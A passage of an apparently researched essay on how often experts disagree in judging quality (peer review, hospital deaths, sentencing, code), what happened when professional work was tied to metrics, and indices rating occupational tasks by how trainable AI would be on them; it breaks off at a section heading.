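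Other studies also find disagreement between experts. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that kappa for a single reviewer ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 on adverse events and from 0.10 to 0.50 on preventable deaths. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis of peer assessments of broader quality of care, in which kappa averaged 0.31.

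Reviewers agree more when a question is narrowed to one that the chart itself answers. In *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and birth records*, reviewers of Japanese children's charts agreed completely on which patients had died in hospital and which had trisomy 21 (Down's syndrome), but only moderately on cardiac arrest and inflammation of the heart muscle.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't rise just because the form is more precise. Klein and colleagues suspect that their committee disagreed because medicine has no clear definition of "preventable". *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three explicit instruments that clinicians used to judge harm from medicines. Kappa between reviewers was 0.53 to 0.55 whichever instrument they used. The instruments agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.88 to 0.99), so changing the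 definition mattered far less than changing the reviewer. Agreement between reviewers was still higher than the Dutch committee's 0.32, so any explicit definition may be better than none, though the cases were different too. When reviewers had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable, kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40.

A finer scale fails in the same way. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, compared a five-point scale of preventability with a scale from 0 to 100, and the second was no more reliable. They also worked out where the variation in scores came from, by splitting each score into three parts:

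score = merit of the case + severity of the reviewer + whatever is left

Cortes and Lawrence had split the NeurIPS scores in the same way, so the two fields can stand side by side.

| Share of the variation in one reviewer's score | NeurIPS 2014 papers | UK hospital deaths | US hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper or the patient's case | 46% | 27% | 23% |
| The reviewer's general harshness or leniency | 9% | 14% | 17% |
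| Everything else | 46% | 58% | 60% |

Differences in harshness between reviewers are easy to fix, because an organiser can subtract them once each reviewer has scored enough cases, but they are the smallest part of the disagreement. Reviewers mostly disagree about which papers or deaths deserve the high scores.

Adding reviewers makes the average rating more reliable. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.35, eight reviews raise reliability to 0.81 and seventeen raise it to 0.90, which matches the 8 to 17 reviews that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues recommend before a hospital punishes anyone over a single case. Few hospitals could afford that for every death. Averaging also changes the findings. British reviewers rated about 9% of deaths definitely or probably preventable in their individual ratings, but the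 share fell below 1% after the researchers adjusted for inconsistency. Many of the verdicts that a death was preventable came from one reviewer on one reading. However, a larger panel converges on the opinion of the average reviewer, which could still be mistaken.

### Tests that use disagreement as the answer key

Medical educators use script concordance tests to score judgment without first deciding who is right. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build them. A candidate reads about an uncertain case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then gets one new fact and rates, from −2 to +2, how far it weakens or strengthens that option. A panel of experts has already answered the same question, and the candidate's marks depend on how the panel's answers were spread.

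*Pain Management in Older Adults* used the usual scoring method, in which the most popular answer among its panel of 13 geriatricians earns full credit and other answers earn credit in proportion to the number of panellists who chose them. If seven panellists chose +1, four chose 0 and two chose +2, then +1 gets 1 point, 0 gets 4/7, +2 gets 2/7, and any other answer gets nothing. The paper states that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, with no outside standard of correctness.

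*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* cites research in which scores on these tests rose with training and predicted later results in oral examinations. This is limited evidence that the tests measure something real, because oral examiners are experts too and may share the panel's habits.

Other test designers remove the questions that people disagree on. More than a hundred people, mostly teaching staff, hospital staff, former students and junior doctors, answered draft questions for a judgment test used to select students in Indonesia. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* reports that the designers kept a question only if at least 70% of respondents took the same side. They kept 412 questions and dropped 176. The resulting test has a respectable answer key, but the dropped questions may have better tested the judgment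 that makes the job hard.

### Judges with the same case, and judges with similar cases

When sentencing an offender, a judge must decide what punishment the offence deserves and what it should achieve. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Eldridge and Partridge (1974) gave federal judges in the north-eastern United States identical reports on a set of offenders. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes the reports as based largely on 20 real cases. Judges reading the same report differed dramatically on whether to imprison the offender and on how long the prison term should be. The main weakness of the design is that the sentences were hypothetical, and a judge may take more care, or feel more mercy, with a person standing in the courtroom.

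Real sentences are hard to compare because each offender is usually sentenced by only one judge, and different judges may get different kinds of cases. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a group that analyses US government records, therefore compares judges only with colleagues in the same courthouse. If a courthouse assigns cases at random, each judge should get a similar mix over time. TRAC found that judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of the 159 courthouses. The gap was over 60 months in five courthouses, and there was no gap in seven.

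The gap between the harshest and most lenient judge tends to be larger where there are more judges, because there are more chances of an extreme. TRAC's "perfect agreement" in seven courthouses means only that the judges' medians matched, so two judges could both have a median of 30 months and disagree about every defendant.

Asylum decisions are a cleaner yes or no, and rest largely on whether the judge believes the applicant and thinks the danger at home is serious enough. GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, found that decisions varied significantly across both courts and judges. In New York in 2007, according to TRAC, one immigration judge denied 91.6% of claims while a colleague denied 9.5%. If those two had heard the same claims, they would have disagreed on at least 82% of them, the difference between the two rates. They heard different claims, and a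 judge who mostly sees applicants from one country may have an unusual rate for that reason alone, but only an extraordinary difference in caseload could explain a gap that size. TRAC still found wide differences within many courts in data through August 2025.

### Reviewers of code

Software engineers agree rather more, at least about code as it stands. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) describes a 2020 dataset in which seventy professional developers made about 2,000 assessments of how easy Java files would be to maintain, with at least three developers assessing each file. They disagreed substantially on 17% of the files. The lack of substantial disagreement on the other 83% is encouraging, although developers using a four-point scale would agree a fair amount by chance.

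Readability is a narrower question than maintainability, but agreement seems to depend more on who is judging than on how narrow the question is. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found mostly moderate to good agreement among developers who had all worked on one codebase. The same team's previous study found much less agreement among developers from very different companies and levels of experience. The two studies weren't a controlled comparison, but the obvious explanation is that colleagues pick up one another's habits. If so, their agreement reflects the house style as much as any general truth about readable code.

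Agreement falls again when people have to explain how a bug got into the code. In *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023), two raters coded the history of changes that had introduced bugs. They agreed well on most variables but poorly on complex ones, such as what the developers had been discussing. One rater might label a discussion as about the design of a solution, and the other as about the solution's intended use. On a second look, they sometimes accepted both labels.

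None of these studies covers how often reviewers agree on whether to accept a proposed change, the decision that matters most in daily work. A software company could measure this with fairly little extra work by sending a sample of changes to two sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did with papers.

### What disagreement is evidence of

A kappa of 0.3 may mean that there was no fact to agree about, but at least three other things can produce the same number.

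One reason experts disagree is that their own judgments are inconsistent. When the same Dutch doctor reviewed a record twice, the two verdicts on whether an adverse event had occurred matched in 81% of cases. When a different doctor did the second review, they matched in 84%. The samples were small (31 and 19 records), but there is no sign that changing the doctor reduced agreement. If doctors disagree with their own earlier verdicts about as often as with a colleague's, differences of principle can't be the main cause of disagreement.

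Experts also disagree because some of them miss information that others notice. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* had four reviewers look for evidence of self-harm in 97 charts. The group eventually agreed that 39 charts contained it, and in 11 of those at least one reviewer had missed the relevant passage. Some of the split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021 arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof and the other did not.

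Experts also disagree because their values differ. The Sentencing Commission cites evidence that judges' philosophies affected their sentences. A judge who wants to deter other offenders and one who wants to rehabilitate this offender can agree on everything in the same report and still choose different punishments. Cortes and Lawrence suspect a milder version of this in peer review, where each reviewer combines rigour, clarity, originality and significance into one score using their own weights. They propose scoring these separately and combining the scores by an agreed rule. That might well raise agreement, but somebody would still have to choose the rule.

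Preventable deaths don't fit any of these neatly. There may well be a fact about whether a patient would have lived with better care, or at least about the odds, but it isn't in the chart, which records only what happened.

Cases where careful people with the same information still disagree are the best candidates for questions with no right answer. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split. They received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers. Of the responses, 48% called the paper borderline with no real disagreement, 45% stood by their own committee and 7% thought the other committee was right. Those who stood by their own committee may have done so out of principle or pride. A companion survey of authors offers stronger evidence. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed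 about which was better roughly a third of the time, though they knew the papers as thoroughly as anyone. Even they might have been weighing different virtues, or favouring the paper they did most of the work on. I don't think this proves that research quality has no true ranking, but it suggests that more careful reviewing would not produce one.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

High agreement doesn't guarantee that experts are right either. For much of the twentieth century, doctors broadly agreed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but a bacterium turned out to cause a large share of them. A student who suspected an infection would have received no marks on a script concordance test from that period.

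Cortes and Lawrence give the deliberately silly example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly but learn nothing about quality. Cortes and Lawrence add that if a conference will make mistakes anyway, inconsistent ones may do less harm. An unusual paper rejected by the wrong reviewers one year can get better ones the next. One paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted. Resubmitting a paper would not help if every reviewer shared the same blind spot, or if one AI system trained on their consensus replaced them all.

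## What happened when professional work was tied to numbers

Governments, hospitals and universities have tied pay, reputation and promotion to numbers without waiting for experts to agree on what good work is. Researchers studying the effects could rarely run experiments, so they had to estimate what would have happened without the numbers. Medicine has the best evidence because several of its schemes were large, started on a known date, and had records of care that the numbers did not cover.

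### Paying British family doctors by indicator

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying general practices according to more than 150 indicators, such as whether diabetic patients had their feet checked. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), supplied 20–25% of a practice's income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme.

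Recorded care was already improving before 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the QOF's effect by including progress that would have happened anyway. Where the data allowed, Ho and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what practices recorded.

| Median difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points | After one year | After three years |
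|---|---|---|
| Indicators that began to earn payment | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Indicators that never earned payment | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Indicators that stopped earning payment | −10.7 | −12.8 |

After one year, 74 of the 83 indicators tied to payments were above their earlier trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. The payments may have become less effective, or the earlier trend may have been impossible to sustain. A practice that already checks 95% of its patients has little room to improve, and the gains were largest where performance had started low.

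The losses after payment stopped are easier to interpret, because recorded care had been steady until then. Scotland dropped the QOF in 2016 while England kept it, so *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) uses England as a comparison group. Within a year, recorded care in Scotland had worsened relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators.

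However, some of the rise and fall came from changes in record-keeping. The QOF counted a missing blood pressure reading as a failure to control blood pressure, so a doctor who stopped entering good readings would appear to be giving worse treatment. Readings that counted towards payment were also systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and were at the payment target. The effect on outcomes that doctors could not simply type in was less clear. Hospital admissions for the conditions the QOF covered fell by 7.7% relative to unrelated admissions by the third year, but other health programmes were aimed at the same conditions. Deaths from these conditions fell no faster than in similar countries.

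The main thing the indicators missed was the relationship between a patient and a particular doctor. Patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after 2004, and many practice staff said in interviews that they were paying less attention to patients' own concerns. The QOF may not be the only cause, since practices were also under pressure to offer quick appointments, which often means seeing whichever doctor is free. The harm to care that the QOF didn't pay for was also modest. The 1.9-point decline comes from one study of 19 indicators, and some other studies found that doctors extended a paid activity to patients for whom they earned nothing. The harm is in the direction Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, but it is much smaller than the collapse in their renovation example.

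A later experiment in Tower Hamlets, east London, shows how hard it is to judge the alternative. There, 29 of 36 practices accepted an offer to leave the QOF for a scheme that promoted more holistic care. In *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) compared them with the seven that stayed and found a small but statistically significant reduction in QOF performance among those that left. The practices chose for themselves, so the two groups may have differed from the start. More importantly, the QOF data did not measure whether care had become more holistic.

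### Publishing surgeons' death rates

New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Between 1989 and 1992 the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%, according to a study cited in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita et al., 2026).

These rates count only the patients who have the operation. Suppose a surgeon sees 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk. A quarter of those 20 will die without the operation. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 2.8 patients die and the published rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns the 20 away, the published rate falls to 1%, but about 5.8 patients die. Risk adjustment is meant to remove the temptation to turn away high-risk patients by comparing deaths with the number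 expected for similar patients. But it can use only recorded data, and a surgeon who has examined the patient usually knows more.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by following all elderly Americans on Medicare who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on therefore couldn't affect which patients were studied. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced similar reports, with changes in other states.

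After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states were about 4–5% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere, as measured by their hospital stays and spending in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. Surgeons did more bypasses, but only healthier patients received the extra ones. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a statistically significant increase among sicker patients in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

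The reports also had a benefit, because more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped for them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They assume that nothing else changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania at the time. The harm to sicker patients also appeared when they compared the two states only with their neighbours, which makes a purely regional cause less likely.

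A survey of New York heart surgeons is consistent with this account. Leivaditis and colleagues write that 66% of them said they would be less willing to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, an operation whose results the state did not report.

New York had been publishing death rates for angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery from inside. In 2006 the state stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood. James McCabe and colleagues found that the adjusted chance of a shock patient getting angioplasty then rose by 28% in New York and 9% in four comparison states. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the comparison states. The medical news site Healio summarised the study in *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016).

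A second study weakens the apparent evidence that doctors had begun treating patients they had been avoiding. It matched New York patients with similar ones in Michigan, which had no public reporting. The share who had angioplasty rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York (Healio, 2016) and from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan (*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*). Treatment was spreading even without a change in the rules, so the size of the New York effect depends heavily on which states it is compared with.

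The exemption may have created its own distortion. Right heart catheterisation, a heart test, is one way to establish that a patient is in shock and therefore exempt. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* notes that doctors used it less on heart attack patients generally, but significantly more on those in shock once the exemption existed.

England got a better result when it began publishing each bowel cancer surgeon's 90-day death rate for planned operations in June 2013. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covered 111,431 patients with the disease, including those who never had surgery. Surgeons performed major operations on 63.3% of patients before publication and 63.2% after. Among patients having planned surgery, the predicted risk of death stayed at 2.7%, but the actual death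 rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend.

Deaths after emergency operations, which did not count towards a surgeon's published rate, barely changed (15.3% and 15.6%). This makes a general improvement in bowel surgery a less convincing explanation, though planned surgery could have improved for another reason. The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer was known to have spread also fell, from 9.6% to 7.2%, but in 2013 the audit had changed how it recorded spread.

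### Doctors' verdict on their own measures

In 2018 the American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, reviewed 86 measures that Medicare used to adjust doctors' pay. According to *ACP calls for a 'time out'* (2018), it rated 32 of them valid (37%), 30 not valid (35%) and 24 of uncertain validity (28%). The College announced that a majority were "not valid", which is true only if the uncertain ones count as not valid.

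Of the 30 invalid measures, 19 lacked enough evidence that following them helped patients. Many also did not specify which patients to leave out. Under those measures, a doctor who sensibly decides that a frail patient would not benefit from a treatment scores worse than one who gives it to everybody. The score does not reflect the decision to make an exception, which takes more judgement than following the rule.

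The College represents the people being measured, so it has an interest in finding fault with the measures. Its method also relies on expert opinion, with a committee scoring each measure on a nine-point scale in five areas. The College found troubling inconsistencies in how leading American organisations had judged the validity of such measures. The cost of reporting is easier to establish. Practices were spending about $40,000 a year per doctor on reporting, or $15.4 billion in total.

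### Cash for papers and promotion for citations

Researchers publish partly to share their findings and partly to earn credentials, and Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, point out that these goals often conflict. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, studied what happens when a country also rewards publication with money. They compared submissions to the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009 with the national policies in force, including cash bonuses for authors and departmental funding that depended on publications.

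Incentive policies as a whole were associated with more submissions and more published papers. However, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) reports that cash bonuses, common in China, South Korea and Turkey, raised submissions but had no effect on publication success. Researchers sent *Science* more papers, and its editors and reviewers had to reject more. Some of the rise might have happened without the bonuses, because research was expanding quickly in those countries.

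Italy tied academic careers to citation counts. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) tracked inwardness, roughly the share of a country's citations that come from its own researchers. If Italian papers receive 100 citations and 25 come from Italian researchers, including self-citations, inwardness is 25%. After the new rules, Italy's inwardness rose relative to the other large research countries in the study and became the highest in Europe in most fields.

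Baccini and colleagues think the most likely cause is that researchers cited themselves more and formed clubs to cite one another. National totals can't prove that anyone did this on purpose, since a country's researchers would also cite each other more if they began to work together more. But to explain the rise, collaboration would have had to increase in most fields at once, at about the same time the rules began. In either case, the higher count isn't evidence that researchers elsewhere found Italian work more useful.

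Incentives worked much better for refereeing, a narrower academic duty. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 referees at an economics journal to different deadlines and rewards. Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four made reports arrive substantially sooner, and so did paying referees $100 to meet the deadline. The reports were about as good as before, and the paid referees were no less motivated after the payments ended. Speed was easy to measure, and most referees had probably been putting the report off rather than spending six weeks thinking about it.

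### Convictions, hours and the lawyer's contribution

Prosecutors can improve their conviction rate the same way surgeons can improve their death rate, by declining difficult cases. The conviction rate doesn't account for the victims whose cases never reached court. Police forces can similarly raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they count as solved, by recording fewer of the crimes they are unlikely to solve.

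Case selection also spoils most comparisons between defence lawyers. An outstanding lawyer may lose often because desperate clients seek out the best. Philadelphia was a rare exception because it assigned one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer to public defenders, effectively at random. The others got court-appointed private lawyers. James Anderson and Paul Heaton compared the two groups in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). Defendants with public defenders were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to get a life sentence, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter.

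A ranking by convictions would have missed much of that difference. But the study doesn't isolate individual skill. The public defenders had salaries and worked in teams, while the private lawyers worked for low fixed fees, so the gap may mostly reflect money and organisation.

Commercial law firms often measure lawyers' work in billable hours, the time charged to clients. A lawyer who ends a dispute with one well-judged phone call bills half an hour, while one who lets it run to trial may bill a thousand hours. Billable hours record effort reasonably well, but by this measure, advising a client to settle reduces the lawyer's output.

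### Counting code

Early software managers counted lines of code. In 1982 Apple asked its engineers to report each week how many they had written. Bill Atkinson, who had just made part of a graphics program much faster by simplifying it, entered −2,000. Counting completed tickets (requests for a fix or a feature) doesn't penalize engineers for shortening code, but a team can raise its count by splitting one job into five tickets.

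Many companies now prefer delivery metrics, which track how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases cause failures and how quickly the team recovers. A team that rushes will score better on release frequency and speed but probably worse on failures, so the set is harder to game than any single count. These metrics still don't measure whether a feature was worth building.

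AI changes what the older counts mean, because code that used to take an engineer a day may now take a few minutes. Faros AI reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, and that their reviews took 91% longer. Teams that adopt AI early may already have been unusually productive, and Faros has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Still, if the number of changes nearly doubles while completed tasks rise by a fifth, each change represents less finished work on average, and more of the labour has moved to reviewers.

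Asking engineers how much AI helps them is not a safe substitute for measuring it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised experiment in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it had the same selection problem as with the surgeons. Many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and METR reported in 2026 that this made its estimates of the speed-up unreliable.

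### Measures that improved care

One of the best-known successes was in reducing infections from the tubes that hospitals place in large veins. From 2003, about a hundred intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist that included washing hands, disinfecting the skin and removing tubes that patients no longer needed. Staff tracked infections and saw the results. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that within 18 months the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of tube use. The study had no control group. When England ran a similar programme, infections fell sharply but no faster after units received the training than before, so some of Michigan's improvement may also have been under way already.

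Surgical checklists have a mixed record. In an early study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgical teams adopted one. Ontario then required its hospitals to use checklists, and the hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but the death rate across 101 of them only fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be chance. One explanation is that teams ordered to use a checklist may just tick the boxes, rather than use it to talk to each other as willing teams do. Another is that Ontario's death rate was already low.

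How easily people can improve a number without doing the work matters more than what kind of number it is. New York and England both published surgeons' death rates, but in England audit staff entered the clinical data and a national register supplied the deaths, so surgeons had few chances to alter either. The audit also covered every patient diagnosed with bowel cancer, so turning people away would have shown up. Hospitals can sometimes change even a death rate through paperwork. *Using a National Representative Sample* cites a drastic increase between 2006 and 2013 in the share of British hospital deaths recorded under palliative care. Recording deaths this way raises the number of deaths expected and makes a hospital look better.

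Measurement also works better when the measured action is already known to benefit nearly everyone it applies to. Hand cleaning meets that condition, but many of the measures that the College of Physicians rejected required a treatment for patients who might not need it. Somebody also has to use the results. *Quality indicators in surgical oncology* found that only 22 of 89 studies comparing hospitals' cancer surgery reported giving the results back to the hospitals or using them to improve care. Publishing results may achieve little by itself. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* includes a study of Cleveland, where deaths declined no faster under public reporting than in the rest of Ohio.

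Even the infection rate doesn't measure how well doctors decide which patients still need a tube. The rate is the number of infections divided by the number of days patients spend with a tube. A doctor who removes an unnecessary tube on Monday may prevent an infection on Thursday, but also lowers that total of days. The patients who still have tubes are the ones who need them, and they are often the sickest, so a unit that makes this decision well could end up with a worse rate.

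## Ratings of occupational tasks by how well AI could be trained on them

Several research groups have tried to predict which parts of each job an AI system could practise using a numerical score as feedback, whereas hospitals and universities mostly learned what their metrics missed after they had begun to use them. The groups work from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 900 occupations as lists of tasks, some as short as "prepare reports".

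### From eight ratings to one number

Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimate how easily a developer could set up reinforcement learning for each of 17,951 tasks in the database. They use a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate the tasks. The model first judges whether each task needs a human body. Those that do, 43.9% of the total, score zero because the index covers training in software, not robots. The model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each number.

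The table shows the average ratings for tasks that passed the screen. The last column is an invented example of how a rater might judge a lawyer's advice on whether to settle.

| Dimension | What earns a high rating | Average digital task | Settlement advice (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 | 2 |
| Simulability | Software can cheaply imitate the setting | 5.6 | 3 |
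| Observability | The relevant information is all in digital form | 5.8 | 4 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task is alike | 4.4 | 3 |
| Decision depth | The task takes one step, not a long chain | 5.4 | 4 |
| Feedback | Signals are immediate and specific | 5.9 | 2 |
| Tool access | The work runs on text or commands | 6.6 | 8 |
| Tangibility | The product can be graded on its own | 6.6 | 6 |

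A formula turns the mean rating into a score from 0 to 100:

index = (mean rating − 1) / 9 × 100

The ratings for settlement advice add up to 32, so their mean is 4 and the index is 3/9 × 100, or about 33. The average digital task has a mean of about 5.7 and an index of 52.

All eight dimensions count equally, so raising verification from the worst rating to the best adds only 12.5 points. A task that nobody could verify but that got a 9 on every other dimension would score 77.8, more than any occupation in the study. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task nobody can simulate is no easier to train on than one nobody can verify. That argument seems to support scoring a task by its lowest rating more than by its average.

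Such a lopsided task is unlikely in practice, because the ratings mostly rise and fall together. One common factor accounts for 69% of their variation. Tasks with clear results may really tend to have quick feedback too, but the same model gives all eight ratings in one response, so the ratings may partly reflect a single overall assessment of the task.

### Clerks, programmers and executives

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by their importance to the job. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders (75.5) and payroll clerks (75.2). Dishwashers and stonemasons are among the 47 occupations that score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations, which include software developers, have the highest average of any large group, at 56.1, and construction has the lowest, at 7.6. Much of that gap comes from screening out physical tasks, since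 the computing average is only a few points above the 52 that an ordinary digital task scores.

Variability and verification are the lowest-rated dimensions. At least a quarter of the digital tasks scored 3 or less on verification. If the raters are right, much desk work has no reliable check, even though it leaves a complete digital record.

Support jobs tend to score higher than the jobs they support. Statistical assistants score 72.0, while microbiologists fall below the median occupation, which scores about 29. In medicine, transcriptionists are above the median, but histology technicians, who prepare tissue for the microscope, score zero because the rater considered all their work physical. The same task description can also get different ratings in different jobs. "Prepare reports" is rated easy to train AI on for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, but hard for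 a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh qualitative evidence and other people's views.

Scores are also highest for mid-level workers, averaging 42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level workers and 34.2 for executives. Entry-level workers probably score lower because more of them do physical work, and executives because they spend more time on decisions that are hard to check.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about managers. He had language models rate about 19,000 tasks on how much people differ in skill at them, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge they need and how far the human brain has an advantage over neural networks. Management was rated the most exposed category of work. His category is broader than the executives in the newer index, but the studies also used different criteria,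 and none of Schaal's four was whether anyone can check the result.

### What the older ratings measured

Ratings of this kind are older than today's language models. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had online workers rate 2,069 work activities from 1 to 5 on 23 statements about their suitability for machine learning. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest at 3.90, just ahead of funeral directors, and massage therapists scored lowest at 2.78. But the middle half of all occupations fell between 3.40 and 3.50, so small changes in the ratings could have reordered much of the list.

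Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that tasks with measurable results tend to suit machines best, so as companies automate them, the remaining work becomes harder to evaluate. They add that workers would then bear more risk, because their pay would depend on a noisier measure of how well they did. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's renovation example, a machine would take over the schedule and the homeowner would pay the builder only for care and advice.

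The best-known index since then, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. Across all occupations, this index has a correlation of 0.912 with Tomei and Klein Teeselink's newer one, and so accounts for about 83% of the variation in it. Among tasks that pass the physical screen, the correlation is only 0.379, and the share falls to 14%.

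The two indices agree mostly in rating manual tasks as beyond what software can do. For desk work, whether a language model speeds up a task is a poor guide to whether a developer could train a model to do it well. The correlation is lower for desk work partly because removing extreme cases weakens almost any correlation.

With physical tasks included, 48 occupations, including chief executives, microbiologists and musicians, are above the median for exposure to language models but below the median for how well AI could be trained on their tasks. A model can draft an executive's memo or summarise papers for a microbiologist, but no agreed test shows whether the strategy or the line of research was a good one. In a large set of online professional profiles, 44% of people in these occupations were managers or above, compared with 18% overall. Writing falls into this group mainly through the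 drafting that such people do. Proofreading, which has clearer right answers, is near the top of both indices.

But these jobs do not account for the whole drop. Microbiologists and musicians also score low because they work with their hands. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink counted only digital tasks, 150 occupations combined high exposure with low trainability. Only 16 of the original 48 were among them, but chief executives still stood out.

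### Whether low-rated work is automated late or never

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a theory of what happens to tasks that are hard to train on. In their model, doing a task produces data, the data make machines better at it, and machines take over when they become cheaper than workers. A machine's productivity at a task is

f × D^η

where D is the data gathered so far and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data stop helping. The factor f differs between tasks. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it is higher for tasks that are easy to verify, because each piece of work then yields more usable data, and lower for long tasks with sparse rewards.

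A low f delays automation but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can make up for it with more data. Suppose f is twice as large for writing code as for settlement advice, and η is 0.5. Making a machine equally productive at both would take 2^(1/0.5) = 4 times as much data on settlement advice. If η were 0.25, it would take 16 times as much.

Whether machines eventually do nearly everything depends on how easily the output of one task can replace that of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is at most 1/η, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, though slowly near the end. If σ is higher, machines may be concentrated in work that is already rich in data, and people may permanently keep the rest. Professional work looks more like the first case because, for example, more legal research can't replace a decision about whether to settle.

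That conclusion assumes that f is above zero for every task. But f may be close to zero for giving better settlement advice than lawyers do, because a law firm's letters record what its lawyers advised, not whether they were right. Farboodi and colleagues do not estimate f for any real occupation. They show that data from one task can help with others, and that if enough tasks are linked this way, full automation follows for any values of σ and η. They leave open how much AI systems actually transfer what they learn.

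### A task list for AI research

O\*NET is too coarse to show which parts of AI research a machine could take over. The closest occupation it lists is computer and information research scientist. The first task listed for that job is roughly to solve problems with hardware and software, which could cover anything from choosing a research programme to fixing a printer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a replacement in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It lists more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, in six categories, and splits a task whenever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. The list deliberately divides work more finely where it requires research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe. This should help readers avoid mistaking gains in AI's coding ability for progress on the whole job.

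Epoch AI also rates how far current AI does each task, from 0 to 5. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the output. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective and warns that a list of human tasks could miss ways of doing research that only machines would use. The scale records who does the work but does not separately rate its quality, so an AI could reach 4 for choosing experiments in a laboratory where nobody had established that it chose good ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI still judged that AI could not automate AI research.

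### Can language models judge what language models could learn?

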